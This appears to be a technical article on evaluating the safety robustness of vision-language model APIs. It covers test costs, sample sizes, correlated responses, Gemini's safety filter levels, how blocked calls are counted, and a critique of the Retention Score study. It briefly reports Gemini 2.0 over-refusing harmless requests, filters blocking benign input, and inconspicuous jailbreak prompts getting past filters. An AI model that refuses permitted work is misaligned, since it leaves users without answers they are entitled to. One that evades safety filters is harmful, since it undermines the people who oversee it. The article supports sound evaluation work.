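Li and colleagues used four groups of 100 faces and sent each face once with each of 20 prompts, which makes 8,000 calls per configuration (one model at one safety setting). They tested GPT-4V in one configuration and Gemini Pro Vision in four, or 40,000 calls in total. Sending each face-prompt pair five times, to see how much the answers vary, would have taken 200,000 calls.

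The judge needs at most one more call per response. Images add less to the cost because the same 400 faces can be used for every prompt and service. The text version of the test is smaller, at 1,000 calls per model.

### Prices in late 2026

Providers charge separately for input and output tokens, and they convert each image into a number of input tokens that depends on the model. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* gives 258 tokens per image for the Live API (which handles real-time conversation), 560 for Gemini 3 Pro Image and 1,120 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. OpenAI's *Pricing* refers customers to a calculator.

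The table assumes 1,000 input tokens per call, including the image, and 200 output tokens. The prices come from Google Cloud, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's price list dates from September.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 8,000 calls | 8,000 calls at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $160 | $80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $128 | $64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $64 | $32 |
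| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $12 | $6 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1.60 | $0.80 |

Repeating the five-configuration test with GPT-6 Astra and four settings of Gemini 4 Argon would cost $416 at full price. It would cost about $50 with GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Reasoning is the largest source of uncertainty in these figures. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Google bills those tokens as output. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for every model in the table. If a model generates 2,000 reasoning tokens before its 200-token answer, the call costs six times as much as it would without reasoning, and the $416 becomes about $2,500. The size of the image matters less. With 80 tokens of text, an image of 258 tokens would lower the estimate by a third, and one of 1,120 tokens would raise it by a tenth.

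The last column applies to batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Google and OpenAI charge half price for it, and Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* shows the same discount for Claude Opus 5. The Retention Score suits batches because the tester fixes all the inputs in advance. A tester who must read each response before choosing the next input can't use batches, but can use Flex, a slower tier for single requests that OpenAI and Google also offer at half price.

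Caching might save more. OpenAI charges $12.50 per million tokens to store input for GPT-6 Astra and $1 to reuse it, compared with $10 for fresh input. If the face image makes up 900 of each query's 1,000 input tokens, storing it once and reusing it for the other 19 prompts would cut the total cost of the images from $72 to about $11. This works only if the service caches such short inputs.

Google uses content sent through its free tier to improve its products. Testers with private prompts have reason to pay for access, because the prompts may otherwise end up in the next model's training data. Prices change quickly. The price of Gemini 4 Argon doubled after November 30, and the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double on January 1, 2027.

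The judge can cost more than the service under test. Suppose a language-model judge takes 1,500 input tokens per response, including its instructions, and writes a 300-token analysis. At OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, rating 8,000 responses costs $48. That is 30 times the cost of generating them with GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's free moderation model would avoid this cost, if it can detect the kind of harm being tested.

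### Waiting for permission to send the next call

Providers also limit how many requests and tokens a customer may send per minute or per day. When OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-4V to developers in November 2023, many accounts could make only 100 requests a day. At that rate, 8,000 calls take 80 days. At 60 requests a minute, they take a little over two hours, and 40,000 calls take about 11 hours.

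A slow test is inconvenient and also less reliable, because the provider may change the service before the test ends. A tester who sends all the prompts for young faces in the first month and those for old faces in the second could mistake the effect of an update for an effect of age. Sending the prompts in random order avoids this.

### The precision of an average

A score computed from a sample of responses differs by chance from the score that an unlimited number of responses would give. For GREAT Score, Li and colleagues proved that the difference is at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if the number of independent samples is at least

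n = 32e · ln(2/δ) / ε²

Here e is 2.718. For an error of ε = 0.05 at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives about 128,000 samples. The proof also omits the factor √(π/2), which widens the range of the scores from 1 to 1.253. Including it raises the number of samples to about 202,000.

An evaluator doesn't need nearly that many. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, gives

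n = R² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where R is the range of the scores. With R = 1.253 and the same error and confidence, n is about 1,160. Li and colleagues started from an inequality that covers much more complicated functions than averages, and paid for its generality with a requirement 174 times as large.

The paper used 500 images per classifier. For that sample size, its theorem guarantees only that the score is within 0.80 of the true value, which rules out very little on a scale that ends at 1.253. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most 0.076 for the same sample. Even that margin is too wide to separate many of the 17 classifiers the paper ranked, some of which scored less than 0.01 apart, although the actual error is usually smaller than the guaranteed maximum.

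With 8,000 independent responses, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of 0.019. But the 8,000 responses in the Retention Score test were not independent.

### Responses that share a prompt

Each of the 20 prompts in that test produced 400 responses per configuration. Some sentence openings lead to abusive responses more often than others, so responses to the same prompt tend to have more similar scores than responses to different prompts. The 400th response to a prompt therefore adds little information to the previous 399.

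Statisticians measure the similarity with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if sharing a prompt makes no difference and 1 if all responses to a prompt get the same score. With N responses in total and m per prompt, the number of independent responses that would give the same precision is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, this is 8,000 / 40.9, or about 196. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody can calculate ρ from the averages Li and colleagues published. At 0.01 the 8,000 calls would count as about 1,600, and at 0.3 as only 66.

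Adding images hardly helps. However many faces the tester generates, the effective number of responses cannot exceed the number of prompts divided by ρ, which is 200 here. Adding prompts helps a great deal:

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Calls | Effective number at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 196 |
| 20 | 800 | 16,000 | 198 |
| 200 | 40 | 8,000 | 1,633 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 6,154 |

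Responses to the same face can also resemble each other. This mattered much less in the original design because it had 400 faces. If sharing a face also produced a correlation of 0.1, the effective number would fall only from 196 to 187.

When a service scores near the maximum, even 196 effective responses give a fairly narrow margin of error. GPT-4V's average of 1.206 is so close to the maximum that the standard deviation of its scores cannot exceed 0.24, however they are distributed. The 95% margin is then at most about 0.033, compared with 0.005 if all 8,000 responses were independent. Li and colleagues report their API scores to four decimal places, without margins of error.

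A tester can get a valid margin of error without estimating ρ by averaging the 400 scores for each prompt and treating the 20 averages as the data. If these averages have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of their mean is 0.10/√20, or 0.022, and the 95% margin is 0.047.

All of this assumes that the 20 prompts represent a larger population, such as all the sentence openings users might send. Most readers of a robustness score care about that larger population. If a reader cares only about these 20 prompts, differences between them are not a source of error, and all 8,000 responses count toward the sample size.

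### Sending two services the same inputs

An evaluator comparing the safety of two services can use fewer calls by giving both the same images and prompts. A difficult prompt lowers both scores, so much of its effect disappears in the difference between them. If the two services' scores on the same input have a correlation of 0.8, comparing them pair by pair takes a fifth as many calls as comparing separate random samples for the same precision.

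With failures instead of scores, only the inputs on which the services disagree help to tell them apart. Suppose 1,000 independent inputs give these results:

| | B fails | B is safe |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 50 | 30 |
| A is safe | 12 | 908 |

Service A fails on 8.0% of inputs and B on 6.2%. Both received the same 1,000 inputs, so the 1.8-point difference has a margin of error of 1.3 points, and B is probably safer. If the evaluator had used a different 1,000 inputs for each service, the margin would have been 2.3 points and the difference could easily have been chance.

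Li and colleagues sent identical images and prompts through all four Gemini settings, so their data would allow this kind of comparison. Anyone else would need the individual responses, because the published averages don't show where two configurations disagreed.

### When no failure appears

A well-defended service may pass every test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent calls is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. After 8,000 calls without a failure, the failure rate on inputs like those tested is probably below 0.04%.

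This calculation again assumes that the calls are independent. If the 8,000 calls provide only as much information as 196 independent ones, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.5%. The test also covers only 20 prompts. Even if none of them caused a failure, up to 14% of prompts could still cause one on at least one of the 400 faces.

The limit also rises when the judge misses failures. If it detects a fraction r of the real failures, a test in which it finds none gives a limit of 3/(rn). One of the Gemini judges that Noe and colleagues tested found 32% of the unsafe responses, which would make the limit about 9.4/n.

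To show that failures are rarer than one in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 independent calls without a failure, which would cost about $240 on Gemini 4 Argon under the earlier assumptions. Showing that they are rarer than one in a million takes 3 million calls and $24,000. A company could afford the calls, but finding 3 million different inputs and judging the responses reliably would be much harder. Even then, the upper limit on the failure rate would apply only to inputs sampled in the same way, not to those an attacker chooses.

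### Run-time savings and what they mean for an API

Li and colleagues say both of their scores are much faster than attacks. They report that GREAT Score is 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack, but the times per image in their table give a range of about 450 to 1,800. For the classifier that took longest to attack, AutoAttack took about eight and a half hours on 500 images and GREAT Score took 17 seconds.

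For the Retention Score they claim a speed-up of 2 to 30 times on open models. The times are in minutes, on four A800 processors:

| Model | Retention-I | Image attack | Speed-up | Retention-T | Text attack | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 43 | 507 | 11.7 | 1,482 | 2,928 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA | 33 | 1,005 | 30.9 | 1,449 | 2,925 | 2.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 106 | 493 | 4.6 | 1,511 | 2,961 | 2.0 |

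The savings are large for images but modest for text, where the score took about a day and the attack took two. Most of the savings in the image test come from skipping the gradient computations that improve an attack image step by step.

None of these ratios applies to a closed service, because the provider runs the processors, while the customer pays for tokens and has to wait when they reach the rate limit. An outsider can't run the slow image attack through an API, so the right comparison is with attacks an outsider can run, measured in API calls.

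GREAT Score takes 500 queries to evaluate 500 faces. The attack that Li and colleagues ran on DEEPFACE could use up to 100 queries per image, so attacking the same number of faces could take up to 50,000.

The Retention Score saves far less. Wang and colleagues tested each VLM directly with 16,320 harmful cases, only about twice the 8,000 calls that Li and colleagues used for each configuration. At the token counts assumed earlier, those cases would cost $131 on Gemini 4 Argon, compared with $64 for the Retention Score. For the extra $67, an evaluator gets responses to real attempts at misuse and doesn't have to rely on an uncertain link between a proxy and attack success. Cost is also not a reason to choose the Retention Score for a closed service because Beyer and colleagues' plain harmful requests are cheaper than either method, with a few hundred being enough to rank open text models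 well.

### Getting more from fewer queries

Most tests give every input the same number of repeats, although some need fewer to give a clear result. For *Bridging vision language model (VLM) evaluation gaps*, Rädsch, Mayer and colleagues (2025) planned to put each of 37,171 questions about images to six people, but stopped asking a question once four people agreed on the answer. They collected 162,946 answers instead of 223,026, a reduction of 27%.

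A tester could send each input twice and send it again only if the two responses differ. This works for finding a service's usual behaviour but not for finding rare failures. An input that causes harm on 1% of calls will give two harmless responses 98% of the time, and the tester will stop testing it.

Stopping a whole test early also needs a rule fixed in advance. Someone who checks for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as one appears, has about a 14% chance of declaring a difference between two identical services, compared with 5% for a single check at the end.

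Another way to save calls is to choose the inputs adaptively, as some school examinations do. Item response theory, the statistical model behind such tests, gives each service a robustness θ and each test item a difficulty b. The chance that the service handles the item safely is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where a describes how sharply the item separates weak services from strong ones. After each response, the program updates its estimate of θ and picks the item whose outcome is hardest to predict.

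The information from one response is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the service passes the item. This is 0.25 when P is 50% but 0.0099 when P is 99%, so 40 well-chosen items can measure a service's robustness as precisely as about 1,000 easy ones. Much of the budget in an ordinary safety test goes to easy items, which strong services nearly always refuse.

The savings depend on knowing how difficult each item is, which testers estimate from models they have already tested in full. These estimates may not hold for a new service. If its developer has trained it on the published items that used to be hard, the program will rate the service as robust and never send the easier items that might expose a new weakness. Evaluators should therefore reserve some queries for randomly chosen inputs. There is also less experience with images because most research on efficient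 benchmarks has dealt with text-only models, as Rädsch and colleagues note.

Rädsch and colleagues asked an average of about 22 questions per image to get more data from each one. This helps a specialist who has only a few hundred suitable photographs, but it doesn't reduce the number of API calls, and answers about the same image are not independent. One of their measures accounts for this by counting an image as passed only if the model correctly answers a chosen share of the questions about it. In a safety test, the share could be 100%, so a face would count as safe only if every prompt sent with it gets a safe response.

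Human labels are usually the scarcest part of the budget, and a method called prediction-powered inference stretches them by combining them with a cheap judge. The judge rates all the responses, and people label a random sample of them. The estimate is

failure rate = judge's rate on all responses + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample

Suppose the judge flags 10% of 8,000 responses. People label 400 of those responses and find that the judge missed 16 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 8 harmless ones. The correction adds (16 − 8)/400, or 2 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 12%. If the responses are independent, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. With human labels alone, the evaluator would need about 660 for the same margin.

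The gain grows as the judge improves, and the estimate remains unbiased even if the judge is poor, provided that the sample is random. Labelling only the responses that look suspicious could bias the estimate, unless the evaluator weights each label to correct for its higher chance of selection.

The price of a label depends on what people have to decide. Rädsch and colleagues paid an annotation company an average of about $27 per benchmark to have people label details such as whether an object was partly hidden, and got the results within two days. Judging whether a page of instructions would really help someone commit a crime takes longer, and some subjects require an expert.

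## How safety settings work and how blocked responses are counted

An evaluator who pays for 8,000 calls may get fewer answers, because the provider's filters can block some of them. The safety settings, which let a customer make the filters stricter or looser, partly determine how many are blocked. The evaluator also has to choose how to count blocked calls, and that choice affects the final score.

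### Gemini's categories and levels

In late 2026, the Gemini API for developers has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. For each category, Google rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the customer picks one of four levels:

| Level | Value in the API | Ratings that lead to a block |
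|---|---|---|
| Off | off | None |
| Block few | block_only_high | High |
| Block some | block_medium_and_above | Medium, high |
| Block most | block_low_and_above | Low, medium, high |

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers that covers Gemini 4 Argon, describes built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Customers cannot switch these protections off. Separate fixed filters block prohibited content and answers that might expose sensitive personal data, such as bank account numbers.

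A blocked call returns an HTTP 400 error with one of four codes. "Safety" means that a filter stopped either the input or the answer, while "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" and "blocklist" all mean that a filter stopped the input. A test program has to read these codes. If it treats every error as a network fault and drops the call, it removes the blocked responses before anyone has decided how to count them.

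### Probability and severity

A filter that blocks content based on its probability of being unsafe can block milder content while allowing more severe content. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, although many people would find the second more severe. At "block few", the filter could then block the first sentence and allow the second.

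The version for cloud customers can filter by severity as well as probability. Google Cloud gives each response a probability score and a severity score for every category, both from 0 to 1, and converts each score into one of the four ratings. By default, the filter blocks a response if either rating reaches the chosen level. Customers can switch to using probability alone, which is the only method available in Google Cloud's web console.

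Whether a response is blocked can depend on the choice of method. One sample response in Google Cloud's documentation has a hate-speech probability of 0.11, rated negligible, and a severity of 0.28, rated low. At "block most", the hate-speech filter would stop this response under the default method but not under the probability method. A tester who reports only the level therefore omits part of the setting. Ratings also can't be inferred from the scores alone, since the cut-offs seem to vary by category. In the same documentation, a harassment severity of 0.22 is rated medium, although it is lower than the hate-speech severity rated low.

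Google Cloud also has two settings that block nothing, "off" and "block none", but only "block none" returns the ratings. This makes it more useful to an evaluator, who can collect each answer once and use its ratings to work out which stricter levels would have blocked it. Testing four levels would then take a quarter of the calls, and every level would be judged on the same answers. However, Google Cloud lets only some customers use "block none" on its generally available models.

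### What "default settings" has meant

In 2024, when Gemini 1.5 was current, Google's guide listed "block some" as the default in all four categories that existed then and did not include an "off" level. By the time of Gemini 2.0, Google had added an "off" level, and the default had become "block none" for newer stable models and "block some" for most others. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the default is "off" because, according to Google, the models are safe enough on their own for most uses.

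Suppose a model writes 10 harmful answers in 100 calls, and the filter at "block some" blocks six of them. A tester who keeps the default settings would measure a failure rate of 4% under the 2024 default and 10% under the current one.

The models changed as well. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the 2.0 models as much safer than the 1.5 models but too quick to refuse harmless requests. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse fewer of these requests and warned that the change could affect automated safety scores. Its staff reviewed the flagged responses and found that the apparent safety losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor. A comparison of Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 at default settings therefore measures the combined effect of a looser filter and a model that refuses less.

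Testers can avoid part of this problem by setting every category explicitly and publishing the values. Looking up the default afterwards is less reliable, because Google Cloud's page lists "off" as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, while the notes to one of its code samples still list "block medium and above". Recording the model version also helps, because Google Cloud says it does not update the adjustable filters for versions it has already released.

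### Filters at Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI

Filter levels with similar names can mean different things at other providers. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service filtered text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, with levels based on severity. By default, it blocked content of medium and high severity, and customers needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off completely.

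Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails worked more like Gemini's settings, since its levels also depended on the classifier's confidence that content was harmful. But Amazon named the levels after the filter's strength, so "low" blocked only high-confidence cases, like Gemini's "block few", and "high" matched "block most". Customers could apply a filter to text, images or both.

OpenAI had no adjustable safety levels for the text its models wrote. It offered a separate moderation service that scored text and images by category, and customers decided what to do with the scores.

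Amazon had rough counterparts to Google's "block few", "block some" and "block most" settings, Microsoft had similar levels based on severity, and OpenAI had none. None of the three companies had an equivalent of Google Cloud's default method, which blocks on either probability or severity. Corresponding levels rely on different classifiers, so setting two services to "medium" does not make their filters equally strict.

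### One hundred responses, four failure rates

Suppose a tester sends the same 100 harmful requests to two services. Service A returns 10 harmful answers and 60 harmless ones, and its filters block the other 30 calls. Service B returns 12 harmful answers and 88 harmless ones, and blocks nothing.

| How a blocked response counts | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| As safe | 10/100 = 10% failures | 12% failures |
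| As failed | 40/100 = 40% failures | 12% failures |
| Excluded | 10/70 = 14.3% failures | 12% failures |
| Reported separately | 10% harmful, 60% harmless, 30% blocked | 12% harmful, 88% harmless, 0% blocked |

Service A looks safer if blocks count as safe, and less safe if they count as failures or drop out.

Counting blocked responses as safe makes sense when measuring how often harmful text reaches the user. Li and colleagues do this in the Retention Score, as do Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) in *BioDisclose*, a benchmark of 480 prompts designed to elicit hazardous biomedical information from five services. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol disclosed detailed information on 21.5% of the prompts, and OpenAI's safeguards blocked another 93. Zhu and colleagues graded those 93 as refusals because the user learned nothing from them, and also reported how many there were.

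This result applies to the service, and the model behind it may behave differently. Excluding the 93 blocked responses would raise the disclosure rate to 26.6%. If the unfiltered model would have given detailed information in every blocked case, its rate would be 40.8%, above the 36.7% that Zhu and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So although OpenAI's service did better than Google's on these prompts, OpenAI's model may not be better than Google's.

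Counting blocked responses as failures makes sense when the user should have received an answer. For harmful requests, this gives a worst case for the model, because it assumes every blocked answer would have been harmful.

Excluding blocked calls assumes that they would have produced harmful answers as often as the other calls did. Any filter that works breaks this assumption, because it stops harmful answers more often than harmless ones. If 20 of service A's 30 blocked calls would have ended in harmful answers, the model's own failure rate is 30%, but excluding the blocked calls gives 14.3%.

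Excluding blocked responses can also leave too little data. For *AssurAI*, a Korean safety dataset, Lim, Han and colleagues (2025) sent 1,160 image-generation prompts to Gemini 1.5 Flash and tried blocked prompts up to three times. About 40% remained blocked. They reported this share separately and averaged the safety ratings of the remaining images. Only three images were left in the multiple-choice group, and their average rating was 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a margin of error of ±4.97.

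Retrying blocked prompts also affects the count. If a filter blocks half of all attempts at random, only 12.5% of prompts will still be blocked after three tries. A published block rate should therefore be reported with the number of attempts per prompt.

Reporting blocked responses separately keeps the most information, because readers can calculate the other three rates themselves. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a filter placed around a small open language model, sorts every prompt into one of four outcomes: the model answered, the model refused, the filter blocked the prompt, or the filter blocked the answer. These categories also show whether the model or the filter prevented the harm.

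### When the blocked service is the one doing the rating

Evaluators also use Gemini to classify or rate material, and a blocked response leaves an item without a label or rating. In *CRADLE BENCH*, Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify mental-health crises in 600 Reddit posts. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid output for 14 posts, and the logs showed the code for prohibited content, a protection that customers cannot adjust. They excluded the 14 posts from Gemini's main results and, in an appendix, counted them as errors.

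| Measure | Gemini, blocks excluded | Gemini, blocks as errors | Nearest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with every label correct | 78.2% | 76.3% | 76.5% (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Average recall across crisis types | 90.6% | 87.2% | 88.5% (GPT-5) |

Gemini beats the best open model on the first measure and every other single model on the second if blocked responses are excluded. It loses both comparisons, the first by a single post, if they are counted as errors. Counting them as errors is better when the model is meant to detect crises, because it misses a crisis if it returns nothing.

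The 14 posts that got no result made up only 2.3% of the test set, but Gemini's published recall for each crisis type implies that they carried 6 of the set's 40 labels for child abuse, or 15%. People describing abuse they had suffered were therefore more likely than others to get no result.

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash label about 5,300 videos as harmful or harmless, once from the full video and once from eight frames with text. Gemini's safety layer blocked 1.1% of the full videos and 1.2% of the frame sets. They could trace 23 of the 64 blocked frame sets to a search term. The block rate was about 4.8% for searches related to nudity, 2.6% for sexually suggestive content, and zero or close to it for gambling, drugs and dangerous challenges. Dropping the blocked videos therefore undercounts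 the most explicit material that TikTok showed to the test accounts.

Saffari and Pierri tested how much the missing verdicts could change the results by counting them all as harmful and then all as harmless. The main rates moved by at most one to three percentage points, and Italy still had the highest rate. This check works for any test and requires no guess about the blocked items, but it is only useful when blocks are rare. For service A, it would give a range from 10% to 40%.

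In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) used a different rule in a test where models sorted jokes into harmful and safe. When Gemini returned nothing because of content restrictions, they counted the response as "harmful". They call this conservative, but it can only raise Gemini's recall, which they treat as the most important measure.

Turning the safety filters down does not always prevent missing verdicts. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations*, Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues (2024) set all four of Gemini's safety categories to "block none" and asked it to rate summaries of news articles. Gemini still refused to rate 80 of 1,600 article-summary pairs (5%). Either a protection that users cannot turn off or the model itself could have caused the refusals. The researchers excluded these pairs and left the explanation to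 future work.

### Harmless inputs that get blocked

If blocked responses count as safe, a service that blocks every call has no failures. Testers can detect this problem only by also sending harmless inputs and measuring how many the service blocks. Google Cloud acknowledges that its filters "might occasionally block benign content or miss harmful content".

Ordinary photographs can trigger a block. When Rädsch and colleagues tested Gemini on pictures of animals, food, kitchens and street scenes, they could adjust the text filters, but changing the image filter required a higher-tier account. As a result, 2% of their tasks went unanswered. Google's current developer guide lists one setting per harm category and no separate control for images.

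Most of a service's blocks can be mistakes even if its filter rarely blocks harmless requests, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of those but also 2% of the harmless ones. It blocks 90 harmful requests and 198 harmless ones, so 69% of its blocks are mistakes. A test of only harmful prompts would show the 90% success rate but none of these mistakes.

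*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* includes 250 safe prompts alongside 720 harmful ones for this reason. The safe prompts come from XSTest, which pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that use similar words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). These safe prompts are meant to confuse filters, so a filter will probably block a larger share of them than of the harmless prompts it sees in everyday use.

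The study compares two ways of using the same filter. The simpler one blocks any prompt whose estimated probability of being harmful is at least 0.5. The other blocks a prompt outright at 0.9 or above and allows it below 0.3. For prompts in between, the model writes an answer, and the filter releases it if the answer scores below 0.5. If the Python question scored 0.6, the simpler method would block it, while the other would release the answer if that scored below 0.5.

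A set of 250 harmless prompts is enough to detect a badly overcautious filter but not to rule out a moderately overcautious one. If a filter blocks none of them, its false-block rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service receiving a million harmless requests a day would mistakenly block 12,000 of them.

For a VLM, the harmless set has to include images, because a photograph can trigger a filter even when the question is harmless. A tester could send each face image from Li and colleagues with an ordinary request, such as "Describe this person's clothes", and compare the block rates for the four groups. If the filter blocks harmless photographs of older people more often, and blocks count as safe, the extra blocks will raise the service's robustness score for older faces even though they make the service worse for older users.

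## Whether scores stay consistent across Gemini's safety levels

Li and colleagues ran their image test on Gemini Pro Vision at each of the four filter levels Google then offered, and on GPT-4V, which had no such setting. They conclude that the Retention Score is "consistent in the security setting levels" of Gemini.

Li and colleagues sent all five configurations the same 400 generated faces and the same 20 sentence openings, chosen to draw toxic continuations. They counted a call that Gemini's filter blocked as a response with zero toxicity. Each group's Retention-I is an average over 2,000 responses.

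| Faces | Gemini, none | Gemini, few | GPT-4V | Gemini, some | Gemini, most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.3025 | 1.1955 | 1.2043 | 1.2322 | 1.2449 |
| Old | 0.2432 | 1.1806 | 1.2077 | 1.2486 | 1.2494 |
| Woman | 0.2300 | 1.1972 | 1.2067 | 1.2325 | 1.2388 |
| Man | 0.2126 | 1.1987 | 1.2052 | 1.2382 | 1.2479 |
| Average | 0.2471 | 1.1930 | 1.2059 | 1.2379 | 1.2453 |

Gemini's score rose at every step, on average and within each group, but almost 95% of the total rise came between "none" and "few". At "none", Gemini scored about the same as LLaVA, the lowest-scoring of the three open models. For old faces, the score rose by only 0.0008 between "some" and "most", a difference that two responses out of 2,000 could explain.

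The order of the groups changed from level to level. At "none", young faces scored highest and men's faces lowest. At "few", men's faces scored highest and old faces lowest, and the rank correlation between the two orders is −0.8. At "some", old faces scored highest and young faces lowest. Some of this may be chance, since the gaps at the stricter levels are small. The filter may also have blocked more calls with old faces at "some", which would raise their score without any change in what the model wrote.

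### Where GPT-4V belongs

In the table, GPT-4V's robustness falls between Gemini's at "few" and at "some", on average and in all four groups, and it is closer to "few". The abstract compares it to Gemini's "medium settings", which is defensible because "few" and "some" are the middle two of the four levels. The results section wrongly places it between "some" and "most". The same sentence appears in the version published at AAAI and on Li and colleagues' project page.

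The gap between GPT-4V and Gemini at the "few" safety level is only 0.013. If the 20 prompts are treated as a sample from a wider population, the margin of error for GPT-4V's average could be as large as 0.033, so other prompts might reverse the order of the two models.

### Why a stricter level could hardly score lower

Google's *safety setting* page from 2024 defines the levels so that each one blocks everything the looser levels block. A blocked response gets the maximum local score of 1.253. A stricter level can block a response that a looser level let through, but it never does the reverse. For a fixed set of responses, no local score can therefore fall as the level gets stricter, and neither can the average:

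R(none) ≤ R(few) ≤ R(some) ≤ R(most)

A filter that ignored the content and blocked calls at random would produce the same averages on Gemini's responses if it blocked 94.0% of calls at "few", 98.5% at "some" and 99.2% at "most". The averages therefore don't show that the filter is effective, although Li and colleagues write that their result "validates the efficacy of Gemini's protective configurations".

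The inequality holds exactly only for fixed responses, but Li and colleagues called the service again at each level, and both the model's wording and the filter's decision can differ between calls. For example, Lim and colleagues got images from Gemini 1.5 Flash for some prompts that it had blocked on an earlier attempt. So a stricter level could score slightly lower by chance.

Changing the filtering method between levels could also change the order of the scores, because content with a low probability of being unsafe can still be severely harmful. This probably did not affect Gemini Pro Vision, since Google Cloud lists probability alone as the default method for models older than Gemini 1.5. The rising scores are therefore useful mainly as a check that the safety setting worked.

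### At least 75% of responses changed

The average rose by 0.946 between "none" and "few". A single response can add at most 1.253 to its own local score, so the share of responses that changed must be at least

0.946 / 1.253 = 75.5%

That is about 6,040 of the 8,000 responses. If the model's text was otherwise the same at both levels, the filter must have blocked all of them. The filter can have blocked at most 95% of calls, because each blocked call contributes 1.253 and the average is 1.193.

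Li and colleagues report no block rates in either the conference paper or the longer version with appendices. They probably could have reported them, because they say Gemini's error messages give reasons for each block. *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis* (2024), which used Gemini Pro at its default level, reports that these messages gave the category and severity of the problem.

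The sentiment study left blocked responses out of its scores. Under that rule, GPT-4V would compare much better with Gemini. The published averages set an upper limit on the average score of the responses that passed Gemini's filter. The more calls the filter blocked, the lower that average must be, so the lowest possible block rate gives the upper limit. The table assumes fixed responses.

| Gemini level | Share of calls blocked | Highest possible average for unblocked responses |
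|---|---|---|
| Few | 75% to 95% | 1.007 |
| Some | 79% to 99% | 1.180 |
| Most | 80% to 99% | 1.214 |

If OpenAI's service blocked few or no calls, GPT-4V's score of 1.206 is better than any average Gemini's unblocked responses could have reached at the "few" or "some" safety level. Gemini scores higher than GPT-4V at "some" only because blocked calls get full marks. A customer might prefer a harmless continuation to an error message, but both get the same score.

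### Three meanings of consistency

A claim that a score is consistent across safety levels can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Meaning | Evidence needed | What Li and colleagues tested |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises with strictness | One service at several levels | Gemini at four levels |
| Services rank in the same order at every level | Several services, each at several levels | Only Gemini had levels |
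| The score tracks attack success at each level | Real attacks on several services at each level | No attacks on either API |

The study tested only whether the score rises with strictness, a result its counting rule almost guaranteed. Its limited evidence about rankings suggests that they change with the safety level. GPT-4V ranks above Gemini at "none" and "few" but below it at "some" and "most", so which service is more robust depends on the level used.

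Li and colleagues attacked only the three open models, which had no provider's filter. Their results therefore do not show whether Gemini is harder to jailbreak at the "most" safety level than at "some", or by how much.

Attack results from unfiltered models are a poor guide to filtered services, because the most effective attack on a model alone may be weak against the same model behind a filter. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) tested eight kinds of attack on models with safety filters and found far lower success rates than jailbreak studies usually report. Some attacks that succeed more than 90% of the time on unfiltered models produced prompts that the filters caught easily. An attack designed to produce less conspicuous prompts got past certain filters more often.

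### How the choice of prompts changes a filter's effect

In a threshold sweep, a tester varies how readily a filter blocks content, then records the results at each setting. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, the November 2026 study of a filter around a small language model, ran its sweep on one stored response to each prompt. Every threshold applied to the same text, so chance variation between calls could not affect the comparison.

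The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, whose requests are openly harmful, and XSTest, whose harmful questions resemble harmless ones. A lower threshold is stricter.

| Threshold | AdvBench prompts answered | Harmful XSTest prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.1% | 89.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.765 | 0.8% | 14.5% | 4.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 7.5% | 10.8% |

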